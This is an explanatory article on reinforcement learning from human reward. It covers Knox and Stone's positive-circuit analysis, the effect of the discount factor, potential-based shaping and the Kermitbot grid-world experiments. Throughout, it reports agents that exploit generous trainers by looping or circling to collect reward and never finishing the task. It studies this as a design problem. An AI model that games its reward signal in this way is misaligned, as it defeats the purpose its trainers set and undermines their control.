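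At γ = 1, a single circuit with positive total reward is enough to ruin an episodic task. An agent that repeats the circuit forever receives an infinite return, while one that reaches the goal receives a finite return, because rewards stop at that absorbing state. A larger reward for the goal does not help. If the trainer gave a million for reaching the door, a robot that gained 0.1 on each lap of the carpet would still overtake that total after ten million laps. Circling forever is therefore the policy with the highest return, and a learner that finds it has fully met its learning objective.

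Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges at γ = 1 does not apply here, because it holds only if the learner must eventually reach the goal.

Discounting makes the loop's return finite, but it can still be very large. If a loop brings an average of 0.5 a step, then at γ = 0.99 it is worth about

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.5 \times 0.99^t = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

The 2012 paper misprints this sum as 100, although the surrounding sentence gives it as 50. Knox and Stone correct the formula in their later journal article. If the rewards around the loop are uneven, its states are worth a little more or less than 50 but still average 50. A trainer with one key for +1 would have to press it about 50 times within a fraction of a second to make the final step to the goal worth as much. At γ = 0.75, the same loop is worth only 2.

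Whether positive circuits form depends on where the trainer gives praise as well as on how much. A trainer could give far more praise than punishment without creating one, if they praised only steps towards the goal and punished each step back as much as they had praised the step forward. A trainer who gave more punishment than praise overall could still create one by being lenient in a single corner of the room. Surplus praise makes positive circuits likely, especially in a large task with many possible loops, but does not guarantee them.

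To avoid the problem, trainers would have to make sure that no repeatable loop in the task gave more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone suspected that this would be very unnatural for a person who is simply reacting to what the agent does. They predicted that γ = 0 would generally work best in episodic tasks with a goal, and tested the prediction in the same paper.

### A corridor with two cells

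The smallest example has two cells, A and B, and a goal. The agent can move from A to B, and from B either to the goal or back to A. The trainer gives +1 for moving from A to B, +1 for moving from B to the goal, and −0.5 for moving from B back to A.

All three rewards have the right sign. The trainer praised both good moves and punished the bad one, though somewhat gently. A TAMER agent in cell B would compare +1 with −0.5 and go straight to the goal. A learner that adds up future reward has to compare +1 with the whole stream of rewards from going back and forth:

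$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

| γ | Return from looping forever, starting at B | Return from going to the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | Loop |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 | Loop |

The loop becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.82, so at Sophie's value of 0.75 the agent would still finish. The exact threshold applies only to this corridor, but the example shows that the same feedback can teach an agent either to complete the task or to avoid the goal, depending on its γ.

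A trainer who noticed the agent pacing would probably try to make the goal more attractive. Raising the reward for the final step from 1 to 10 moves the threshold for γ only to about 0.976, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would keep pacing. The reward would have to be more than 24.6 to stop it, or about 250 if γ were 0.999.

Increasing the punishment for the step back from −0.5 to −1 makes going to the goal the better choice at every γ, which a tenfold increase in the reward for the final step could not do. One lap then earns zero at γ = 1 and slightly less than zero at lower γ. But the trainer would have to know that the punishment needs to cancel the earlier praise, and a person who thinks of −0.5 as "that was a bit wrong" has no reason to make that calculation.

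### What a constant surplus does

The corridor's rewards are those of an even-handed trainer, who gives +0.75 for a good move and −0.75 for a bad one, with 0.25 added to each. This constant is called a reward offset. Separating it from the rest of the reward makes it easier to see where the harm comes from.

Let the offset be c. Over an episode of T steps, it adds

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

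to the return, or simply cT at γ = 1. If c is positive and γ is above 0, this gain grows with T, so a slow agent receives more of it than a quick one and an agent that never finishes receives the most. With c = 1, the gain is:

| γ | Finish in 1 step | Finish in 20 steps | Finish in 100 steps | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 18.2 | 63.4 | 100 |
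| 1 | 1 | 20 | 100 | Infinite |

At γ = 0.75, an agent can gain almost nothing by taking 100 steps instead of 20. The offset matters mainly near the goal, where the agent earns 1 by finishing on the next step and 4 by never finishing. A short-sighted agent with a generous trainer may therefore approach the goal sensibly and then hesitate in front of it. At γ = 0.99, delaying increases the agent's return even when it is much further from the goal.

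Looping in the corridor has a high value because of the offset. At γ = 0.99, an offset of 0.25 on every step forever is worth 25. The even-handed part of the reward alone would make the loop slightly unattractive, at about −0.4. The two add up to the 24.6 in the earlier table.

A negative offset instead favours short episodes. This suits a task that can end only at its goal. If a task can also end in failure, a harsh trainer may make failing quickly the best policy, because ending the episode stops the punishment.

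A continuing task never ends, so adding c to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), provided γ is below 1. The best policy therefore stays the same. Knox and Stone make this point in the later article, where they describe the goal of an episodic task as effectively a penalty, because the agent leaves a world full of positive reward. If the corridor were a continuing task and the agent went from the goal straight back to A, then at γ = 0.99 repeated trips to the goal would earn +1 at every step, for a return of 100. Pacing between A and B would still return only 24.6, so the agent would have no reason to do it.

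Real trainers are unlikely to raise every reward by the same amount. They may overpraise actions they find charming and let certain mistakes pass, and this uneven surplus can change the best policy even in a continuing task. The offset calculation therefore applies only to the part of the bias that raises all rewards equally.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Programmers had seen agents go in loops to collect reward well before anyone connected such loops with human trainers. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A reward given only at the goal leaves an untrained agent with almost nothing to learn from, so they gave extra reward along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the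 goal and did not punish it for riding away.

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent learned to ride its bicycle in circles around the starting point. Their account, quoted in Klassen's seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives the radius as 20 to 50 metres. The agent received reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and no penalty on the half where it moved away. Randløv and Alstrøm had in effect acted as trainers who praise progress and are too kind to punish its reversal. But they had written the reward as a rule, so they could find the fault and change it.

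Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. A move from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 6 earns +3, and the move back earns −3. Any loop ends at the potential where it began, so its extra rewards add up to zero. Under this rule, the bicycle agent would have received negative rewards on the half of the circle where it rode away from the goal.

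The same cancellation works with discounting. If the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

after T steps, because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the goal has potential 0, the last term disappears when the agent reaches it. If the agent never does, and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero. Either way, the extra reward totals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. No policy can collect more of it than another, so the best policy for the original task remains the best.

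Klassen illustrates the difference with a short row of states in which each ordinary step earns −1 and the final step to the goal earns 100. Adding 3 for every step in the right direction makes a step forward worth +2, while a step back still earns −1. Going forward and back then earns +1 each time, and without discounting, repeating this eventually earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the extra reward comes from a potential, the step back earns −4 and the pair earns −2, the same as without the extra reward.

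Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards that are safe in every task. Other forms can work in a particular task, but the designer needs to know something about that task to be sure. Ng and colleagues traced several known faults in reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. Knox and Stone cite both this paper and the bicycle experiment as earlier discussions of positive circuits, and say that to their knowledge nobody had previously linked the problem to human reward or to whether a task is episodic.

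Potential-based shaping shows what is wrong with the corridor trainer's feedback. If the goal has potential 0, B has −1 and A has −2, then at γ = 1 each of the two steps forward should earn +1 and the step back should earn −1. The trainer gave +1 for each step forward but only −0.5 for the step back.

But potential-based shaping can't replace the trainer's judgement, because it is safe only in the sense that it doesn't change which behaviour is best under some other reward. Sophie's program had its own reward for a finished cake, so shaping rewards could have been added to it safely. A TAMER agent has no reward except the trainer's. If the trainer's feedback in the corridor followed the formula exactly at γ = 0.99, going to the goal from B and pacing forever would both be worth exactly 1. The agent would no longer gain by looping, but it would have no reason to finish either.

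## Testing discount factors with real trainers, 2012

Knox and Stone based their case against far-sighted learners on arithmetic, so they tested it with rewards from real people. Their 2012 paper reports two experiments on episodic tasks. In one, they replayed the recorded rewards of earlier trainers to a new learner at many discount factors. In the other, new people trained agents live over the web. A live trainer can see the agent going wrong and respond, whereas recorded rewards stay the same whatever the agent does.

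### Old rewards for a new learner

The recordings came from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on the mountain car task. Knox and Stone built a reward model from the first 20 episodes of each person's log and froze it. Each frozen model supplied the rewards for Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, which they had extended to look up to three steps ahead. The algorithm ran for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps, so the worst possible score was −400. Knox and Stone measured performance over the last 500 episodes.

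At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. At γ = 1 the learners drove well at first, some for much longer than others, and then quickly dropped to −400, so a designer who stopped the test early would have thought the agent worked. The delay makes sense because all values started at zero, and the learners could find out a loop's value only by going round it.

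The learner collected more predicted human reward per episode as driving got worse. For all 19 models, it collected more at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of them, every discount factor that produced the worst score also yielded more reward than any that produced a better score. The other three broke this pattern by 15% or less.

Learners with high discount factors drove badly but collected more reward, so they were succeeding by their own learning objective. If high discount factors had simply made learning too hard, these learners should also have collected little reward.

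The rise in reward shows that cars earned more reward by not finishing than by finishing, but it doesn't establish that they were going in loops. An episode that lasts 400 steps leaves more time to collect reward than one that ends after 100, so even a car that wandered aimlessly could earn more under a reward model that gives mostly positive reward. The evidence for loops comes from Knox and Stone's observations of learners trained on five of the models at γ = 1. Each learner repeated roughly the same circuit until the episode ran out, and the learned values along these circuits were all positive.

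The results at the two extremes do not depend much on the use of Sarsa(λ). At γ = 0, the best policy always takes the action with the highest predicted reward in the reward model. At γ = 1, repeating a loop with positive total reward is always among the best policies. For values of γ between 0 and 1, a better learner might have found policies with more reward, and Knox and Stone acknowledge that it could have driven differently.

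The larger weakness is that all 19 people had taught an agent with γ = 0, so they could praise every decent push of the accelerator without considering how the rewards added up. They would presumably have started punishing the car if they had watched it rock in the valley for a minute, but a frozen model of their feedback keeps rewarding it as before.

The way the models learned may also have exaggerated the problem. Like the original TAMER, they did not learn from steps that received no feedback. If a trainer praised the good steps and gave no feedback on the mediocre ones, the mediocre steps were not counted as zeros, and the model could predict praise for them too. That would make positive circuits more common in the models than in the feedback the trainers intended.

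### Kermitbot looks for water

For the live experiment, Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The agent was a simulated robot called Kermitbot, which had to find water in a grid of 30 cells with walls between some of them. It moved up, down, left or right about every 0.8 seconds, and it stayed in place if it walked into a wall. The shortest route took 19 steps.

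Trainers watched instruction videos, steered the robot to the water three times, and then did a practice training session. One key gave reward and made the screen flash blue, and another gave punishment and made it flash red. The real session ended once the robot had reached the water five times, or after 300 steps (four minutes). To motivate the trainers, the half whose robots did best earned 25% more.

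The agent used an algorithm that Knox and Stone named VI-TAMER in their later article. It learns a reward model as TAMER does, but chooses its actions by value iteration, a standard planning method. The program has a map of the grid, so it knows which cell s′ each action a leads to from a cell s. It repeatedly recalculates the value of every cell as

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \bigl[\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

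where R̂(s, a) is the human reward that the model predicts. It does this for all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so when the trainer's feedback changes the model, the plan catches up within a few steps at most. The agent is therefore nearly always following the best policy for the reward model it has at that moment. If it does the task badly, the fault lies in the learning objective or the rewards, and hardly at all in slow learning. This was the reason for choosing such a small grid. With γ = 0, VI-TAMER acts just like TAMER.

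The website assigned each person at random to an agent with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The results were:

| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the water five times | Reward models with a positive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Knox and Stone chart the success rates without giving the counts. The counts in the third column are those that fit their significance tests, and the range for γ = 0.99 follows from their statement that success fell steadily as γ rose.

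Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the discount factor made no difference. For γ = 0 against γ = 1, the probability is 0.0006, so chance is a very poor explanation even with 17 people. For γ = 0 against 0.9, it is 0.0325, which would miss the usual 0.05 threshold after a standard correction for three comparisons. For γ = 0 against 0.7, it is 0.44, so there is no evidence that moderate foresight did harm. They report no test of γ = 0 against 0.99, although many designers would use 0.99.

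### How common the loops were

The grid was small enough for Knox and Stone to check each finished reward model for repeatable loops with a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. A preview of the results in the later article gives 86.6%, which does not match the count. All 35 agents would have avoided the goal if they had maximised the return at γ = 1.

All ten trainers of the γ = 0 agents created positive circuits, and all ten agents did the task well. The feedback taught these agents exactly what the trainers wanted, so the circuits were not a mistake that better trainers would have avoided. The same feedback would have made an agent with γ = 1 fail the task.

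The seven trainers without a positive circuit all gave less than 0.63 points of positive reward for every point of negative reward. But half of the trainers who gave more negative than positive reward still created a positive circuit somewhere in the grid.

These circuits are in the reward models, whose predictions may differ slightly from the feedback trainers would have given for each step. The model generalised slightly between neighbouring cells, so praise in one cell raised the predicted reward in the next, and its predictions for cells the robot never visited were extrapolations. Unlike the mountain car models, though, it treated silence as zero reward. If a trainer praised the robot in one place and later stopped giving feedback there, the predicted reward would fade as the robot kept returning. This makes the circuits harder to dismiss as a side effect of the method.

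### More praise went with less success

For each trainer, Knox and Stone divided the total positive reward by the total negative reward. At each discount factor, the trainers whose agents never reached the water had higher ratios than all the others. The ratio that separated failure from success was lower at higher discount factors, so agents that gave more weight to future reward failed at a smaller share of positive reward.

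The agents that never found the water received the highest ratios of reward to punishment from their trainers. Trainers who simply judged results would have done the opposite, punishing failing agents more than successful ones. The positive circuits explanation predicts the observed pattern, which is hard to explain without it.

The ratio of positive to negative reward also fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.54 for all 42 trainers and −0.76 for those whose agents reached the water at least once. Chance alone would very rarely produce correlations this strong (p ≤ 0.0005 for both).

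They suggest two reasons. High discount factors may filter out generous trainers, because their agents never reach the goal, and may also pressure trainers to punish more. Filtering can explain only the stronger correlation among successful trainers. The correlation among all 42 includes the trainers who failed, and the website assigned people to discount factors at random. The discount factor must therefore have changed what people did, unless the exclusions discussed below distorted that correlation.

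### How the agents changed their trainers

At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more positive than negative reward, as nearly everybody had in the earlier TAMER experiments. At γ = 0.7, close to the value in Sophie's Kitchen, five of the eight trainers were mainly positive, two were mainly negative and one was exactly balanced. At γ = 0.99 and 1, most trainers were mainly negative, which no earlier study had reported. Two thirds of all 42 trainers were mainly positive, and subtracting the other groups leaves a positive majority at γ = 0.9. The change from mostly positive to mostly negative trainers therefore seems to occur between γ = 0.9 and 0.99.

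One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group said in the survey afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked." A planner that has found a loop with net positive reward would behave this way. More praise for a step in the loop only reinforces the agent's existing plan, whereas enough punishment makes the loop no longer worth repeating and forces the agent to try something else. Thomaz and colleagues had suspected the reverse in Sophie's Kitchen, that players gave up on punishment because the robot seemed to ignore it. In both cases, people may have been using the signal that got a visible response.

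It is less clear how much the trainers changed. An agent with γ = 1 spends more time doing the wrong thing, so a trainer who always praises good steps and punishes bad ones will punish it more without any change of attitude. The survey remark describes a deliberate change of method, but it comes from one person. Separating a change in the trainers from the effect of the agent's behavior would require comparing how trainers in different groups judged the same step in the same cell, which Knox and Stone do not report.

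Later work shows that people's standards do shift. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people tended to praise a virtual dog for taking a detour if it had behaved badly before, and to punish it for the same detour if it had already done as well or better.

The discount factor is not the only thing that can turn a trainer negative. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, trained TAMER agents in a similar grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route again took 19 steps. One of the researchers did all the training, with ten trials at each of four discount factors, and carried on each time until the agent had learned an optimal route. The share of feedback that was positive was:

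| γ | Ordinary TAMER agent | Agent that first saw one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 28% |

This trainer gave overwhelmingly negative feedback even at γ = 0, where all ten of Knox and Stone's trainers had been mainly positive. Results from a single expert are weak evidence of how ordinary users behave, but they show that someone can train an agent successfully while punishing it about four times as often as praising it. The share of praise rose when the agent started from a demonstration. Li and colleagues found that these agents made fewer wrong moves, so the trainer had less to punish.

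Positive-reward bias depends at least on how the agent behaves and who is training it, so a designer could not measure it once and subtract it. The recount of 46 TAMER trainers therefore probably overstates how generous people would be to a far-sighted agent.

Most people training the far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99 and 1) had shifted to mainly negative feedback by the end of a four-minute session, but most of their agents still completed fewer than five successful trips. With more time, these trainers might have discovered how much punishment it takes to keep the agents out of every loop, or they might have given up.

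### Making all reward negative

If positive totals cause the problem, a designer could map the two keys to a small punishment and a large one, so that no signal is above zero. Each lap of a loop would then lower the agent's total, so the agent would do better by ending the episode. This should work in the grid world, where an episode can end only at the water. A trainer could get the same effect alone by never pressing the reward key, which Knox and Stone describe as simple but counterintuitive.

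Knox and Stone reject purely negative reward as a general solution because a task may also end in failure. Suppose the agent receives −1 per step, the water is 19 steps away, and a pit that also ends the attempt is 5 steps away. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the water receives a total of −19, while one that jumps into the pit receives −5. When Knox and Stone later added a pit to the grid world, they expected purely negative reward to produce agents that failed repeatedly. A designer who knows that no such pit exists can safely use purely negative reward, but human reward was meant to let the trainer decide which endings are good.

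Silence causes a further problem because VI-TAMER counts a step without feedback as zero. If every key press is negative, zero is the best reward available, so an agent could settle into a loop where the trainer has stopped pressing keys. To prevent this, the designer would have to give silence a negative reward too. The reward would then look much like the programmer's usual −1 per step, and an agent with that reward and a map of the grid can find the shortest route without a trainer.

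### Paying more for the goal

At γ = 1, a big reward for reaching the goal does not work, though trainers are likely to think of it first. VI-TAMER recalculates its values 40 times per step. If the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for pushing against a wall, each recalculation adds another 0.5 to the value of that cell. The value rises by 20 every 0.8 seconds and reaches about 1,500 after one minute. To match it, the trainer would have to press the reward key 1,500 times as the robot reached the water, and the cell's value would exceed that a moment later.

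Training with any high discount factor also has a practical problem. The trainer can reward the final step to the water only when the robot takes it, and a robot that keeps circling never does, so the model never includes the reward that might have led the robot there.

Knox and Stone mention, but did not test, a stronger version in which the agent receives positive reward forever after reaching the end, instead of zero. The program can calculate the total immediately. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step after the end is worth 100, more than a loop worth 50. At γ = 1, both totals are infinite, so the added reward would not make ending better than looping. Like all-negative reward, this version makes every ending attractive, so an agent could earn the same bonus by failing.

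### Telling trainers what to do

The instruction videos in the grid-world experiment explained the keys and compared the job to training a dog. They did not explain that the agent might add up its rewards, or that praise for a step forward should not exceed the punishment for a step back. The experiment therefore shows how motivated people train an agent after some practice, but not how well they could train it if someone explained the problem to them.

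Knox and Stone accepted that instruction can change how people train, but they wanted an interface that people could use naturally. They thought designers should choose a discount factor that suits human reward instead of expecting people to adapt to the algorithm. They also suspected that some algorithms might be incompatible with human trainers even after instruction and practice. This is plausible for γ = 1. People can probably prevent a loop from yielding net positive reward in a two-cell corridor, but in a grid with many possible loops they would need to keep track of the total reward around each one.

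Researchers have since pursued the idea of shaping people's feedback to fit the algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which people compare two short stretches of behaviour instead of pressing reward keys. Endless behaviour was still a concern. The paper reports using γ = 0.999 in an episodic delivery task because a policy based on a badly learned reward function could keep the episode from ever ending.

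### Small groups and one interface

Each group had seven to ten people, so only the difference between the extremes is reliable. The perfect score at γ = 0 may be partly luck. Knox and Stone repeated that condition with 20 people in a later study and got a lower success rate, although that difference could also be chance (p = 0.29).

Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five discount factors but left eight of the 50 out of the analysis. Two of the eight were in the γ = 0.7 group, three were in the 0.99 group, and three were in the γ = 1 group, with none from 0 or 0.9. Some had mistyped a code or had faulty logs, and three were removed for giving too little feedback. If those three had given up on an unresponsive robot, leaving them out makes the far-sighted agents look better than they were. Knox and Stone do not report which groups the three were in.

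All the trainers also watched the same videos, worked in the same grid, and used the same two keys, worth +1 and −1. Knox and Stone warn that changing any of these could give qualitatively different results. For example, a slider like the one in Sophie's Kitchen would let a trainer give one very large punishment without pressing a key repeatedly.

Finally, the experiment did not control how generous the trainers were. Far-sighted agents got less praise and did worse, and within each group the most generous trainers had the worst agents. But a direct test of the explanation would change only the end of the episode, which is what makes surplus praise harmful according to the positive circuits argument. Knox and Stone next removed the episode's end and kept the grid, keys and discount factors the same.

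## Making the task continuing, 2013 to 2015

A generous trainer makes the goal of an episodic task unattractive to the robot because rewards stop there. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone therefore made the task continuing. In their version of the grid world, the step that reaches the water takes the robot back to the start, and the discounted reward from all later trips counts towards the value of that step. Trainers saw no difference, because the robot also reappeared at the start in the episodic version. The researchers remark that one can equally regard the task as episodic and the program as tricking the agent into treating it as continuing.

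Knox and Stone published the full account in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in August 2015, adding a continuing version of the mountain car test.

### The corridor with a way back

In the two-cell corridor, the trainer gave +1 for stepping from A to B, +1 for stepping from B to the goal, and −0.5 for stepping back from B to A. If the goal now leads to A, both moves from B end in A. The same future rewards are then available after either move, so only the immediate rewards differ, and moving to the goal is better for any discount factor γ.

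An agent that keeps going to the goal earns +1 at every step, which gives it a return of 1/(1 − γ) from B:

| γ | Pacing between A and B forever | Going to the goal, episodic | Going to the goal, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | 100 |

In the continuing version, the goal's advantage over pacing is 1.5/(1 − γ²), so it grows as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

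An earlier proposal for fixing the episodic task was to give the agent a positive reward forever after it finished. Making the task continuing has much the same effect, as Knox and Stone point out, but the bonus adjusts automatically. Finishing is worth as much as starting again, after one step of discounting, so a trainer who praises everything raises the value of the goal along with the value of every loop.

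The corridor is an easy case, however. When γ is close to 1, the agent is roughly comparing average reward per step, so it will still choose a loop whose average is higher than that of a full trip. Suppose a trainer in the grid world gives nothing along the 19-step route and +5 on arrival, but has praised the robot for pacing near the start, at an average of 0.5 a step. At γ = 0.99, endless trips to the water are worth about 24 from the start, and pacing is worth 50. The arrival reward would have to be about 10.4 to make the two equal, compared with about 60 in the episodic version. Making the task continuing therefore reduces the problem considerably, but a trainer can still create a loop that keeps the robot from the water.

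### VI-TAMER step by step

VI-TAMER, the program behind the Kermitbot experiments, runs four processes at the same time.

The first chooses the robot's moves. Every 0.8 seconds it looks up the robot's cell s and scores each of the four moves a as

$$\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

where R̂ is the predicted reward and V(s′) the value of the next cell. It takes the move with the highest score and opens a record of the cell and the move, with a reward of zero.

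Like TAMER, the second process divides the credit for each key press among the recent records. It assumes reaction times of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds.

Once a record is too old to receive further credit, the third process uses it to correct the reward model and then deletes it.

The fourth process is value iteration, which keeps the values of all 30 cells up to date with the reward model. The two versions of the task differ only in how the program values the move that reaches the water:

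$$\text{episodic: } \hat{R}(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{continuing: } \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma V(\text{start})$$

### The grid world again, without an end

For the continuing study, Knox and Stone recruited 25 people through Mechanical Turk for each of the same five discount factors. After exclusions, they had 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 trainers, from the lowest discount factor to the highest. Sessions could last for ten trips or 450 steps, but to match the episodic study, they counted an agent as successful if it reached the water five times in the first 300 steps.

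Success rates were similar at every γ below 1. The highest was at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 agents succeeded, compared with one to three of seven in the episodic study. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 succeeded, and at γ = 1, 12 of 23 did. No difference between any two values of γ was statistically significant, though the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.057). With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and γ = 0.99 may have ranked highest by luck. But far-sighted agents no longer failed almost every time.

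Knox and Stone describe this as the first known success in training a far-sighted agent from live human reward. They exclude the prosthesis controller because its steps were so short.

The exclusions are less worrying here than in the episodic study, where six of the eight people removed came from the groups with γ = 0.99 and 1. This time those two groups lost two people each, and each of the other groups lost four or five. If trainers of far-sighted agents had been giving up in frustration, their groups would probably have lost more people than the others.

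In the episodic study, the most generous trainers had the worst agents. In the continuing study, by contrast, trainers with higher ratios of positive to negative reward had more successful agents at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, with correlations of about 0.6 or more. The correlation was also positive at γ = 0.99 and 1, but that could be chance. Trainers who judge by results would be expected to praise better agents more. Among the fully successful trainers, the ratio no longer fell as γ rose, excluding γ = 1 (correlation −0.06, p = 0.66). People who trained an agent with γ = 0.99 apparently no longer had to be harsh to succeed.

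### Why γ = 1 makes no sense here

At γ = 1, the return cannot rank policies in a continuing task. In the corridor, repeated trips to the goal bring 1 per step and pacing brings 0.25, yet both sums are infinite. Knox and Stone kept γ = 1 in the study only for comparison with the episodic results. (Average-reward methods, which rank policies by reward per step, avoid the problem.)

Twelve of the 23 agents still succeeded. This is possible because VI-TAMER never reaches the infinite sum. After 300 steps, it has recalculated each value about 12,000 times, so each value is a large total over a long but finite stretch of behaviour. The differences between these totals can still lead the robot to the water.

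### What far-sighted agents learned besides the route

If success is about the same at every γ below 1, a designer might as well choose γ = 0 and avoid planning. Success rates therefore don't justify foresight, so Knox and Stone looked for a justification in what the successful agents could do after training.

A trainer can use reward to teach a far-sighted agent what to achieve as well as what to do. Giving +1 at the water and 0 elsewhere specifies only the goal. Some participants, however, described something close to giving +1 for every step on the intended route and −1 for every other step, which specifies only the route. It was therefore uncertain whether people's rewards contained any information about the goal.

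In the first test, the experimenters placed each trained agent in ten cells away from the shortest route and gave it 100 steps to find the water. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents reached it from all ten cells. Agents trained at lower discount factors did so less often. Some of the cells may have been new to the agent. In a new cell, the model predicts a reward near zero for every move, so a myopic agent has almost no basis for choosing one, while a far-sighted agent can choose moves that lead toward cells with high values.

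This shows a bit less than it seems to, because an agent that heads back to the nearest praised cell and follows the old route from there would pass without having learned that the water is the goal. Knox and Stone acknowledge that far-sighted agents may also have visited more of the ten cells during training.

The second test is harder to pass that way. The experimenters put an obstacle on the shortest route, two cells from the water, and set the predicted reward for the two moves into the blocked cell to zero. The robot had to leave the route its trainer had taught.

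| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the water five times | Of those, agents that got round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

None of the agents with γ = 0 or 0.7 got around it. Knox and Stone report no significance test, but Fisher's exact test on the counts for 0.9 and 0.99 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison includes only agents that had learned the task. This is reasonable for examining what they had learned, but the groups are no longer strictly random.

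More than half of the agents with γ = 0.99 still failed, and nobody reports what they did instead. Perhaps the detour lowered the average reward per step because it was longer and crossed cells where the trainer had given no praise, and a loop on the old route then became more valuable than reaching the water. If so, the continuing version had protected these agents from such loops only while the taught route was open.

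Knox and Stone nevertheless see a "tantalizing prospect" in these results, because an agent that learns the goal could find a much better way to reach it than its trainer had in mind. This could not happen in the grid world, because the trainers had already steered the robot to the water and the best route was easy to see.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of the field, summarises the work as a trade-off in which far-sighted learning coped better with a changed layout but let agents exploit their trainers' positive bias. According to the survey, the continuing version of the task overcame this drawback. That summary is fair for a planner that covers all 30 cells, but the next experiments used planners that could not cover every cell, and their results were less encouraging.

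### Planning only near the robot

A real task can have millions of states, and no program can recalculate all of them 40 times per step, so most practical methods concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Q-learning does this too, because it changes the entry for the action the agent has just taken. To test how this local focus affects learning from human reward, Knox and Stone kept the grid world and γ = 0.99 but replaced the full planner with a local one, which they called aVI-TAMER.

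The local planner simulates sequences of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates the values along them. It chooses the sequences with UCT, a search method used successfully in earlier programs for the board game Go. UCT favours moves that look good so far, with some extra weight for moves it has seldom tried.

Twenty-six people were recruited to train agents with each planner in the continuing task, and after exclusions 22 remained for the full planner and 19 for the local one. Agents with the local planner did much worse. Fewer of them reached the water ten times (p = 0.0001), and their median time to the first arrival was 250 steps, or more than three minutes, compared with 70 steps for the full planner.

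Knox and Stone doubt that the local planner was merely short of computing time, although it made a median of 589 updates per step and the full planner made 4,800. Each cell allows four moves, so the number of possible sequences quadruples with each additional move. Four times as many updates would therefore let the planner examine every sequence less than one move further ahead. The 589 updates amount to about 15 imagined sequences of 40 moves, barely enough to try every combination of the first two moves. The water is 19 moves away, and there are about 275 billion combinations of 19 moves.

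Their own explanation is that positive reward keeps the robot near places it already knows. Every cell's value starts at zero. Suppose the trainer has praised the robot near the start, so that the model predicts an average reward of 0.5 per step there. Each time the planner updates those cells, their values rise, eventually towards 50. Cells it has not updated stay at zero, however close they are to the water. The robot moves towards the cells with high values and stays near them, so the planner updates them again. Maps of the learned values fit this account, since many cells far from the robot's path still had their original value of zero.

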